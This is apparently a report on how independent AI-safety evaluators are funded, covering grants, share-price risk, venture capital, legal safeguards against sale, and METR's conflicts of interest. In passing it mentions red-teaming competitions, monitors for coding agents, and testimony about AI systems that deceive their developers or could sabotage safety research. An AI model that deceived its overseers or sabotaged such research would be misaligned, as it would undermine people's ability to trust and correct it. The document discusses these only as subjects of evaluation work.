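Mentoring is the harder part, because it takes time from grantmakers who already have little to spare. Ten fellows at three hours a week each would take up most of one experienced person's time. Funders should probably start with two or three fellows each and give them a small budget to spend without prior approval. A senior grantmaker could review the grants afterwards, which is quicker than approving each one in advance. Even so, a fellowship that starts in early 2027 will do little to help with the first large wave of donations.

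Prizes and other payments for results let funders judge finished work, which is easier than judging a plan. They also suit people who don't know any grantmakers. METR needed more tasks that Claude Mythos 5 would reliably fail, so a funder could offer $20,000 for each new task that meets a published standard. Two hundred accepted tasks would cost $4 million, and people could build them without any developer's permission.

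Payment for results works badly for most of an evaluator's other work. A team can't pay salaries for a year in the hope of winning a prize, and an outsider can't compete for a prize that depends on access to unreleased models. A prize for finding dangerous behaviour would also reward alarming conclusions. A sensible prize would reward a well-made test whatever its result, following the AI Evaluator Forum's rule for embedded evaluators. Prizes also shift labour to a later stage, because somebody competent has to check the entries, and many of those may be poor.

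Larger unrestricted grants save the most labour. One $26 million grant may take a grantmaker a few weeks to investigate, while a thousand grants of $26,000 would take a large staff all year.

This remedy has limits too, since a grant to an organisation that can't hire will go unspent. Before giving a large sum, a funder should check how many good people the evaluator hired in the past year, how many stayed, and how many each manager supervises. If those figures are good, the funder could offer a large grant on terms like Resolution's, with part of the money depending on hiring. Large grants also favour organisations that are already large, and a field with only two or three well-funded evaluators would offer few second opinions.

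For the next year or so, the best plan is probably to give large unrestricted grants to the few evaluators that can show they are hiring well, and to let regrantors fund small teams quickly. Task prizes can run alongside these grants at little cost. Fellowships for grantmakers should also start now, because the shortage of grantmakers will probably last.

### When AI share prices fall

Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market showed how quickly pledges can change in value. The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November. The founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, so its value fell from about $150 billion to $119 billion within days. By 24 November the shares were trading below the offer price (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*). On 4 December they rose 11% to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026,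 *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer calculates that, as the lock-ups end, the number of tradable shares could be more than double the number sold in the offering by early February. Heavy selling could therefore push the price down further just as employees become free to donate.

Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that evaluators' income now rises and falls with the value of the companies they evaluate. Coefficient Giving is exposed to those valuations too, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Effective altruist charities have already lost a major source of funding in a collapse: in 2022, the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried,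 one of their main backers.

A fall in AI shares would help evaluators somewhat, because developers pay their staff largely in shares and would find it harder to outbid everyone else for researchers. But most of an evaluator's costs would stay the same, because it would still have to test models and pay its staff.

An evaluator can estimate the reserve it needs, in months of normal spending, by multiplying three numbers: the share of its income that depends on AI wealth, the fraction of that income it might lose, and the number of months the loss might last. The table applies this calculation to the five-developer organisation budgeted earlier, which spends about $35 million a year before adding to its reserve.

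| Income that depends on AI wealth | Fall in that income | Length of the fall | Reserve needed | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 12 months | 2 months | $5 million |
| 70% | 60% | 24 months | 10 months | $30 million |
| 90% | 80% | 24 months | 17 months | $51 million |

The six-month reserve in the earlier budget would easily cover the mildest case. In the middle case it would run out after about 14 months, so an evaluator that gets most of its money from AI wealth should aim for a reserve of at least ten months. Many funders hesitate to give to a charity with that much in the bank, so the director should show them the calculation.

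The reserve should be in cash or short-term government bonds. A fund that tracks the whole US stock market is a poor choice because big technology companies make up so much of it. For the same reason, an evaluator that receives AI company shares should sell them the day they arrive, which also removes a conflict of interest.

A three-year grant of 10,000 shares a year could be worth $900,000 in the first year and $300,000 in the third, so the evaluator should ask the donor to promise a dollar amount. It should also ask whether the money for later years is already in cash and, if not, delay any hiring that depends on it. A donor with a donor-advised fund can solve the problem quickly by asking the fund to sell enough shares to cover the whole grant.

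## When venture capital suits an evaluation organisation

An evaluator can sell shares instead of relying on donations. Venture investors can provide large sums quickly, and a company, unlike a charity, can give shares to its staff. But investors want to sell their stake later at a much higher price, and an organisation that mainly publishes reports on a few developers can rarely offer them that.

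### What a venture investor needs

A venture fund collects money from institutions such as pension funds and universities, buys shares in perhaps 20 or 30 young companies, and usually has about ten years to sell the shares and return the money. Most of the companies earn the fund little or nothing, so it looks for companies that could each repay the whole fund if they succeeded.

Suppose a $50 million fund buys 15% of an evaluator, and later share issues reduce its stake to 10%. For that stake to be worth $50 million, the evaluator has to sell for $500 million. If buyers pay ten times yearly revenue, the evaluator needs revenue of $50 million a year. With six developers as its only customers, it would have to charge each of them about $8.3 million a year.

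The table compares those six developers with 2,000 businesses that use AI.

| What the fund gets | Revenue needed per year | From each of six developers | From each of 2,000 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its $50 million back, if buyers pay ten times revenue | $50 million | $8.3 million | $25,000 |
| Three times its money, if buyers pay ten times revenue | $150 million | $25 million | $75,000 |
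| Its $50 million back, if buyers pay twice revenue | $250 million | $42 million | $125,000 |

A mid-sized business could plausibly spend $25,000 a year on security software. A seller with 2,000 such customers could also risk annoying one, since losing it would reduce its revenue by 0.05%, compared with 17% for a seller whose only customers were six developers.

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for embedded evaluation. Buyers pay ten times revenue for software companies because those companies can serve another customer at very little cost. An embedded evaluator needs another team for every developer, much like a consultancy, and consultancies often sell for only one or two times revenue. At the cost per developer in the earlier budget, covering six developers would cost about $49.5 million a year, so revenue of $50 million would leave almost no profit.

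Investors have paid far more than ten times revenue for some testing companies. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source close to the deal who said that Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, was valued at $450 million. Irregular described its yearly revenue at the time as "millions". If that meant $5 million, investors paid 90 times revenue to bet on a market that barely existed yet.

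A sale to a developer can also give venture investors the return they need, even if the company has very few customers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* put the interpretability company's value at $1.25 billion in February 2026. OpenAI later considered buying it for $5 billion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At that price, a 10% stake would have been worth at least $500 million, whatever Goodfire's revenue. The sale would also have made OpenAI the owner of one of its own evaluators.

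### Which evaluation work sells

Work is easiest to sell when customers need it repeatedly and software can do most of it, and security testing fits this description best. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) describes three connected products. In Arena, a public competition, more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. Gray Swan uses the records of their attacks to train Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's AI system before release, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while the system is running. Each new attack can improve the product for every customer without a researcher having to visit them.

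Security testing also has an obvious buyer. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), a market-research guide, points out that heads of corporate security already have budgets and are used to buying protection against new threats. Mindgard, a British AI security company, fits this pattern. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* reports that the company raised $30 million in response to customer demand.

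Monitoring tools sell for similar reasons. A company that lets AI agents edit its software wants to know when one deletes the wrong files, and needs that monitoring every day. An evaluator that has spent years studying how agents misbehave has a good start on building such a tool.

Certification and testing for insurers are newer. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had raised $15 million to provide audits, certificates and insurance for AI agents. A business that wants cover first has its agent audited against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. The audit result then informs the liability cover, according to FinTech Global's *AI underwriting firm AIUC raises $15m to boost adoption*.

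Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate tests, because they will lose money on claims if they accept lax audits. This incentive works best for frequent, limited losses, such as those caused by an AI agent that leaks customer records or promises refunds it shouldn't. It works poorly for the disasters that METR and Apollo Research worry about, because every policy has a maximum payout and an insurer has little reason to pay for tests of harm far beyond it.

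Public reports on a developer's risks are much harder to sell, for the public-good reasons given earlier, but they can still work as advertising. Gray Swan tells prospective customers that 11 recent system cards cite it, and a company with thousands of business customers might gain by publishing an unflattering ranking of the big developers. However, such a company would choose subjects that interest its customers. A bank, for example, wants to know whether outsiders can trick its chatbot, and is unlikely to pay to learn whether a developer's unreleased model is sabotaging safety research.

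### Four venture-backed companies

In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures (Irregular, 2025). Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists its government work and publications. Goodfire has raised money three times, starting with a $7 million seed round (a start-up's first large investment). *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors in Goodfire's second round.

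| Company | Money raised | Customers and partners | Public work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | $40 million in May 2026 | More than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Tests cited in 11 system cards; an open attack competition | Link |
| Goodfire | $207 million in three rounds | Partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute | Interpretability research, including a way to halve one model's false statements | Goodfire |
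| Irregular | $80 million | OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government | Tests cited in system cards for three OpenAI models; papers with Anthropic and the research institute RAND | Irregular |
| AIUC | $15 million in July 2025 | Businesses that use AI agents | The AIUC-1 standard | Fortune; FinTech Global |

All four do useful work, and three of them help developers test models before release. But they plan around their customers. Gray Swan will spend part of its new funding on selling to businesses. Madrona, one of the two firms that led the investment, justifies it in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* mainly by the amount of office work that AI agents could do once they are secure. Irregular describes its business as "practical tools" and says it "is not about governance or theory".

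Goodfire has moved furthest from evaluation. It now puts more effort into helping customers train models and extracting scientific knowledge from models. In one project, it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by the company Prima Mente. That could be worth more to the world than another evaluation of GPT-6, but a donor who wants evaluations shouldn't expect Goodfire's investors to fund them.

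Totals for venture investment in AI safety are a poor measure of funding for independent evaluators. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $817 million in 33 deals from January 2025 to March 2026, but omits $295 million that Goodfire, Irregular and AIUC raised in the same period. Almost half of the counted money went to general security platforms for businesses. Another $150 million went to LMArena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The other eight companies it classes as evaluation or red-teaming raised $57 million in total. The list is still useful for finding companies to look up.

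### Why Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It said it was changing because demand for its research and tests was growing quickly, it could not serve that demand at scale as a nonprofit, and it expected safety for the most capable AI systems to become a large market (Apollo Research, 2026).

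The money from Apollo Research's investors is for products, starting with a monitor for AI coding agents. A separate team builds these products. Apollo said donations would continue to pay for part of its policy work and some of its research, so it did not expect customers to pay for everything it considers important.

Its public work has continued so far. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate in September about AI systems that deceive their developers, and its six-person team at OpenAI plans to publish two reports. But ten months is too short to show whether this work will last. It will come under pressure when a paying customer needs the same researchers the week a public report is due, or when the company needs its next investment and sales are behind plan.

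### Investors who want safety as well as profit

Some funds choose companies partly for their effect on AI safety. Juniper Ventures has invested in both Apollo Research and Goodfire. 50Y led Apollo's round, and Apollo's other investors include SAIF and Macroscopic Ventures, which is also one of the larger donors to AI safety. Halcyon combines a grantmaking nonprofit with a venture fund. None of the funding announcements discussed here lists it as an investor, so founders may want to ask which evaluators it has backed.

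A founder should also ask what return the fund has promised its own investors. If they are pension funds, its managers need large sales as much as any other fund's managers do. If they are donors who would be content to get their money back, the fund needs much less. Such a fund might pay $2 million for 10% of an evaluator, and could recover that if the evaluator were worth $20 million. At a valuation of ten times revenue, the evaluator would need revenue of $2 million a year, a twenty-fifth of what the $50 million fund needed. A small evaluator could earn that from a few contracts.

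Even a patient investor may have little power. B Capital led Goodfire's $150 million round, and Juniper was one of nine investors that Goodfire named. Unless Juniper negotiated a right to block a sale, the other investors could presumably outvote it.

Start-up programmes can push a team to become a company very early. Seldon Lab ran its second programme in San Francisco from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profit companies. One participant was Luthien, a nonprofit developing safety products for coding agents. It formed a public benefit corporation, partly to join the programme and partly because grants were slower than the market it wanted to influence. It was also waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. Because a four-month programme is a poor reason to choose a permanent legal form, a team in that position should first ask whether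 it wants to build a product.

### What founders gain and give up

Venture capital can arrive quickly. Goodfire raised its $50 million less than a year after it started, and three times as much the following February. But as Resolution's $160 million grant showed, the best-connected founders can get similar amounts from a donor about as fast. Venture capital has a bigger advantage for founders who have something to sell but are unknown to grantmakers.

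Venture capital lets an organisation offer its staff shares, an advantage that no grant can match. An employee with 0.2% of Goodfire would have held $2.5 million in shares at the February valuation. Spread over four years of work, that is $625,000 a year, close to the $830,000 in shares that the average Anthropic employee receives. But Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange, whereas Goodfire's staff may have to wait years to sell theirs and could end up with nothing.

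Investors usually also have the right to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything. Under such terms, if somebody bought Gray Swan for $40 million, the investors who put in $40 million in May could take all of it. Employees' shares can therefore end up worthless even at a small, steady evaluator that would please a donor.

Owning shares also gives staff a reason to want the company sold. At $5 billion, that 0.2% of Goodfire would have been worth $10 million. An employee with that stake who found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models would have had to report it to a company that might soon make her rich.

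Founders used to grants can also be surprised by how much of their company they sell in the first investment. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* values AIUC at about $57 million including the new investment, so its first investors bought roughly 26% of the company for $15 million.

Venture capital suits a team whose main product is software that thousands of businesses would buy, and whose founders would be content if selling it became most of their job. AIUC and Gray Swan fit that description. Venture capital is a poor fit for work like METR's, because few customers would pay for its reports. A team like METR can still make tools. Transluce, a nonprofit, offers a program called Docent for analysing what AI agents have done, and its assessment at OpenAI is meant to inform the public as well as the company.

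A team that wants to sell products and do public evaluation should probably set up two organisations, with the public evaluation in a nonprofit that has its own donors and staff. Apollo's separate product team is a weaker version of this, because one board still divides money and people between products and research.

### Can a legal form prevent a sale?

Security firms have bought several companies that test or protect AI systems. The clearest example in New Market Pitch is Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, completed in July 2025. Two months later, CrowdStrike moved to buy Pangea and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. Selling to a security firm is less worrying than selling to a developer, because a firm that doesn't build the most capable models has less reason to hide their flaws. But the new owner can still stop publishing research or turn a general testing tool into a feature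 of its own product.

Public benefit status would not have blocked a sale like Protect AI's. Most American start-ups register in Delaware, where the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its public purpose against the shareholders' profits. As in an ordinary takeover, the directors can still agree on a price with a buyer, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can then approve the deal. The buyer does not have to keep the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue if the directors ignore that purpose. They normally need at least 2% of the shares between them, and many of them would profit from the sale.

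Public benefit corporation status makes it easier for directors to refuse a high offer, because they do not have to argue that waiting will make shareholders richer. Goodfire, which described itself as a public benefit corporation in its first funding announcement, turned down an offer from OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, it reportedly did so because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The law may have helped, but Goodfire's leaders made the decision, and new leaders could decide differently.

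A developer may not even need to buy the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that during the talks Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. OpenAI could try to hire him and a few colleagues without a shareholder vote. Neither a charter nor a nonprofit parent can stop employees from leaving.

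Nonprofit ownership offers more protection against a sale, though less than donors may assume. When Apollo changed form, the new company bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit. Apollo Research says an outside firm valued the property and the company paid that price. This was proper, because a charity can't give its assets to private owners but can usually sell them at a fair price. After such a sale, the investor-backed company controls the research. The sale left Apollo's nonprofit with money to spend on its mission, possibly on helping the field of evaluation grow.

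A nonprofit parent can give public officials a reason to intervene when a company restructures, and the power to set conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit parent did not prevent its business from becoming a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded concessions, and the nonprofit kept control. An evaluator with no charity involved would not have that protection.

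Board seats are a weaker safeguard. Apollo reserves one of its three current board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for his forecasts about AI. The other two directors can outvote him unless he also has a veto, and Apollo has not announced one. Apollo plans to add a second mission director if the board grows to six, and it is still working on other safeguards.

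Luthien relies mostly on its founders to protect its mission. Their shares carry seven times the normal votes, so they keep a voting majority until they own less than an eighth of the company. That majority lets them refuse any buyer, but it also lets them accept one. The charter also allows an outside body to choose a director to guard the mission, but Luthien has put off filling the seat and has set no deadline.

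A single special share, held by an independent nonprofit, would protect an evaluator better. The company would need the nonprofit's consent before selling itself to a developer or changing its public purpose. The nonprofit should have its own income and no right to any of the sale price, so that it gains nothing by agreeing. Investors who think a developer is the most likely buyer will pay less for their shares or refuse to invest.

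Founders should create this share before they take any outside money, because afterwards investors would have to agree to give up rights they already hold. They should also sign a contract that gives the nonprofit a copy of the company's tests and the right to publish any finished report if the company is sold. This would prevent a developer that bought its evaluator from suppressing the findings.

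## How to find conflicts of interest in an evaluator's funding

A special share can stop a developer from buying its evaluator, but a developer can influence an evaluator without owning any of it. The developer may pay the evaluator fees, give it free tokens, offer its staff jobs or cut off its access, and the developer's shareholders may donate to it. Each of these gives someone at the evaluator a reason to soften a finding, and that reason is a conflict of interest even if nobody acts on it. Outsiders can almost never prove that someone softened a finding, so they have to look for conflicts of interest instead.

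### Seven routes of influence

| Route | Where to look | Serious if |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The evaluator's funding page; the developer's announcements | The fee depends on the findings, or one developer supplies more than 15% of income |
| Donations from developers' staff | The evaluator's donation rules | Senior staff give, or one developer's staff together supply more than 15% of income |
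| Funders who own shares in developers | Developers' funding announcements; foundations' tax returns | Most of the income comes from funders whose wealth is mainly in one developer |
| Free computing | The evaluator's website; disclosures in each report | Work would stop without one developer's tokens |
| Access that the developer can withdraw | The redaction statement in each report | The developer can block publication, or can end access because of a finding |
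| Staff moving between the two sides | CVs and personal websites; disclosures in each report | Someone assessing a developer still owns its shares or is discussing a job there |
| Personal ties | Usually only the evaluator's own disclosures | A partner, housemate or close relative of an assessor gains from the result |

The 15% threshold comes from the international ethics code for accountants, which requires extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than that share of an audit firm's fees for two years running. An evaluator could defend a different figure, but it should choose one before a developer offers it money.

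Donors' names are the hardest thing to find. The public version of a US charity's Form 990 leaves them out, so it is quicker to search funders' filings. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists the grants they made and the investments they hold. Neither form identifies rich individuals who give directly to an evaluator.

A reader should also check for ties to the developer's rivals, because an evaluator could please one company by being hard on another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds but would let it continue the assessment. The two main American heart associations have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. An expert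 with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

### METR's fees, donations and tokens

METR is a good test of the checklist because it has unusually strict rules about money and some determined critics. It passes the first check because it has never accepted funding from AI companies. In November it published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for eleven weeks of work but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

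Other evaluators do take fees. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as in older industries. That is reasonable, but a rule against all fees is much easier for an outsider to check.

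METR's rule on donations from developers' staff has become much stricter. When it wrote its older fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as their gifts made up less than half of its funding. An evaluator that got 45% of its income from Anthropic's staff would have met that limit, but could lose nearly half its budget if one report offended them. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which also covers gifts that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. The new rule is more convincing because it shuts METR out of much of the money that Anthropic's staff are about to give away.

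The rule still has gaps. It does not mention outside investors or former employees who kept their shares. METR also accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview's, to which an employee could have donated without choosing METR. For small gifts, METR recommends a website that passes donations on in batches, so it presumably relies on those donors to obey the notice.

METR publishes a useful list of its supporters, but the list is incomplete and ends by thanking "many others". METR's confidentiality policy has six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and covers funding, among other subjects (METR, 2026). Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but a reader can't rule out a conflict of interest involving a donor whose name METR keeps confidential.

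Free tokens are METR's clearest remaining dependence on developers. Gyges argues that refusing cash doesn't make METR independent if it accepts tokens worth millions of dollars, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell. METR does not publish their value. If each of its 25 or so technical staff used $500 of tokens per working day, as the earlier budget assumed, they would use $2.9 million worth a year, not counting tokens used for testing. METR probably spends around $25 million a year, so the free tokens would be worth more than a tenth of its budget.

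That is large but probably not serious by the table's standard, because several developers supply tokens and METR could do much of its data analysis on a rival's model. METR could settle the question by publishing the value of each developer's contribution at list price.

### Funders with shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's own announcements are the best starting point. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also investing. All three now fund AI safety, Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz through Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that Anthropic named among its investors in 2025.

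These investors' current holdings are much harder to find. A company listed in the US must name anyone who holds more than 5% of its voting shares. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $56 billion, so an investor could own tens of billions of dollars' worth without appearing in the filing.

The nonprofit that took over Moskovitz and Tuna's stake may be their foundation, Good Ventures. In a social media post in September, Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. That figure needs checking against the foundation's Form 990-PF before it is repeated. The form must report the year-end market value of the foundation's investments, but the 2026 return, the first to cover the period since Anthropic's listing, is not due until May 2027. If another nonprofit holds the stake, the reader will need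 that organisation's return as well.

Tallinn doesn't file such a return for his personal investments. The 2021 announcement shows that he bought shares, but anyone who wants to know how many he still has will need to ask him.

The amounts traceable to these investors are modest next to METR's $71 million in recent commitments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation of $548,000 was less than 1% of that. Gyges found a larger sum, $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it and the $548,000 together make up about 15% of the total.

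This is well below "most of the income", the standard in the table. But METR doesn't publish what it received from Schmidt Sciences, the Jane Street donors or The Audacious Project's backers, so the true share could be much higher. A list of METR's ten largest donors, with the amounts they gave and any stakes they hold in developers, would show whether it meets that standard.

### Access, jobs and friendships

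METR's right to publish has varied from one assessment to the next. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR staff changed none of their conclusions. The veto is still serious, because if Anthropic had used it, outsiders might not have known the review existed.

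The November assessment had better terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing material that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but readers can't check it.

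None of these terms stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Gyges contrasts METR with a bank supervisor, who works for the government and whom the bank can't remove. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Yet METR's team at Anthropic works in the company's offices and on its equipment, for as long as Anthropic allows. An embedded evaluator can hardly avoid such dependence. The arrangement would be safer if Anthropic had to give several months' notice before ending it and publish its reasons.

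The most serious problem Bak-Coleman found was that one of the evaluators on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about working there. METR's answer of "No" in the AEF-1 checklist was accurate, because the question covers only staff who work for the developer at the same time. METR also disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. But the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so one member with a possible job offer could have had a lot of influence.

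METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a better test than the checklist. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should list every possible conflict on an assessment and what the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR also promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Discussing a job with the company under assessment seems to fail that test, and the simplest remedy would have been to move the staff member to other work.

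A contributor's past job at an AI company is less worrying than shares they still own in it. METR's Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI before he contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. The journal PNAS asks its contributors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluators could easily do the same. They shouldn't ban former employees, because their inside knowledge is too useful to lose.

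METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would have to step aside. He adds that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, funded the organisation that METR grew out of.

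Most friendships won't appear in any public document. METR could keep people with close ties off the relevant assessment and say how many it had excluded. With about 35 staff, it may sometimes struggle to find replacements, so the shortage of experienced evaluators also causes conflicts of interest.

### Are formal rules enough?

Bak-Coleman would object to examining these routes separately. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Even if nobody acts improperly, an evaluator would know that damaging a developer would also hurt the people who fund her work, employ her friends and might hire her next. Funders can also shape the field by choosing what to support, because organisations whose work they like will grow and others won't. A rule against taking a developer's money would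 not remove these influences.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil industry, with investors in BP and Shell funding a charity that funds the companies' environmental inspectors. Few people would trust those inspectors much, even if they were all honest. He concludes that independence depends partly on what outsiders can reasonably believe, so an evaluator can't establish it just by publishing a policy.

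Gyges reaches a similar conclusion about METR, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would be worth doing because it would probably cost far less than one evaluator's salary, and someone outside METR would judge how its conflicts look to outsiders.

When a foundation holds Anthropic shares, it has more to give away if they rise, and the groups it supports can hope for larger grants. Falling valuations would put those groups' budgets at risk. This is true even if the funders no longer profit personally, as with Moskovitz and Tuna, who can't spend a nonprofit's Anthropic shares on themselves. Bak-Coleman expected funders to make this point, and it does answer the charge of personal greed.

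METR's best defence is that it has published findings a company would not normally want made public shortly before selling shares. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think an Anthropic risk report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

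A sceptic could reply that METR still agreed with Anthropic in November that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Criticising a company's reasoning while accepting its main conclusion does the company little harm. METR's independence will face a harder test if it ever concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to release.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for evaluators to certify much, so the evidence itself should be open to everyone. Outside researchers could then catch a biased conclusion whoever had paid for it, and readers would rely less on an evaluator's independence. But after Anthropic's redactions, readers still depend on METR's judgement, so METR's conflicts of interest still matter.

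The critics have shown that METR's rules don't remove all the reasons for bias and that AEF-1 misses some obvious ones, but not that bias made any METR finding wrong. Gyges expects METR to be too easy on Anthropic, whereas Bass thinks the same money rewards exaggerated warnings about AI. Both could be right, since an evaluator might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still be too easy on one company.

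### What medical research shows about sponsors

Bak-Coleman points to medicine, where researchers have measured how sponsorship affects research. The best summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, published by Cochrane, a nonprofit that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways.

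| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

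If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

The usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients fairly and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and were better at hiding which treatment each patient received. Bias could still enter through decisions these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Evaluators face similar decisions. A team that picks easy tasks, or gives up early on trying to make a model misbehave, can get a reassuring result from a carefully run test.

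These numbers apply best to evaluators that a developer pays directly, such as Accenture. They are much weaker evidence about METR, because the review didn't measure the effect of a study's donor owning shares in the manufacturer. Even for direct payment, the effect may not all be bias, since companies may choose to sponsor trials of treatments they already expect to succeed.

A favourable result is also harder to define for an AI developer than for a drug company, which wants its drug to work. METR's November estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before could both attract investors and alarm regulators. A reader looking for bias should therefore decide, before reading the report, which result would have helped the company.

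Sponsored studies were less likely to have conclusions that matched their own results. Readers can check an evaluation for this mismatch by reading its results before its summary, unless the developer has redacted the results.

AI safety evaluation is still too small a field for a similar study. To reliably detect a rise in favourable results from 50% to 64%, researchers would need about 400 evaluations, half by evaluators with ties to the developer and half by evaluators without them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found only about 166 outside evaluations of any kind in 75 system cards.

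## How to separate who pays from who evaluates

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, and said in the same announcement that funding for such work should come from elsewhere. Accenture's team will attack the models to find weaknesses, study whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff directly.

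Anthropic is paying directly because nobody else is ready to. It would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet, as Stanciuc reported. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

This is a reasonable excuse for a first contract. Setting up a trust with independent trustees would have taken months, and Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators only that month. The excuse is weaker for a five-year plan in which Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year, almost five times the cost of the five-developer organisation budgeted earlier. Anthropic could still put the later years' money into a trust and let the trustees hire the evaluators.

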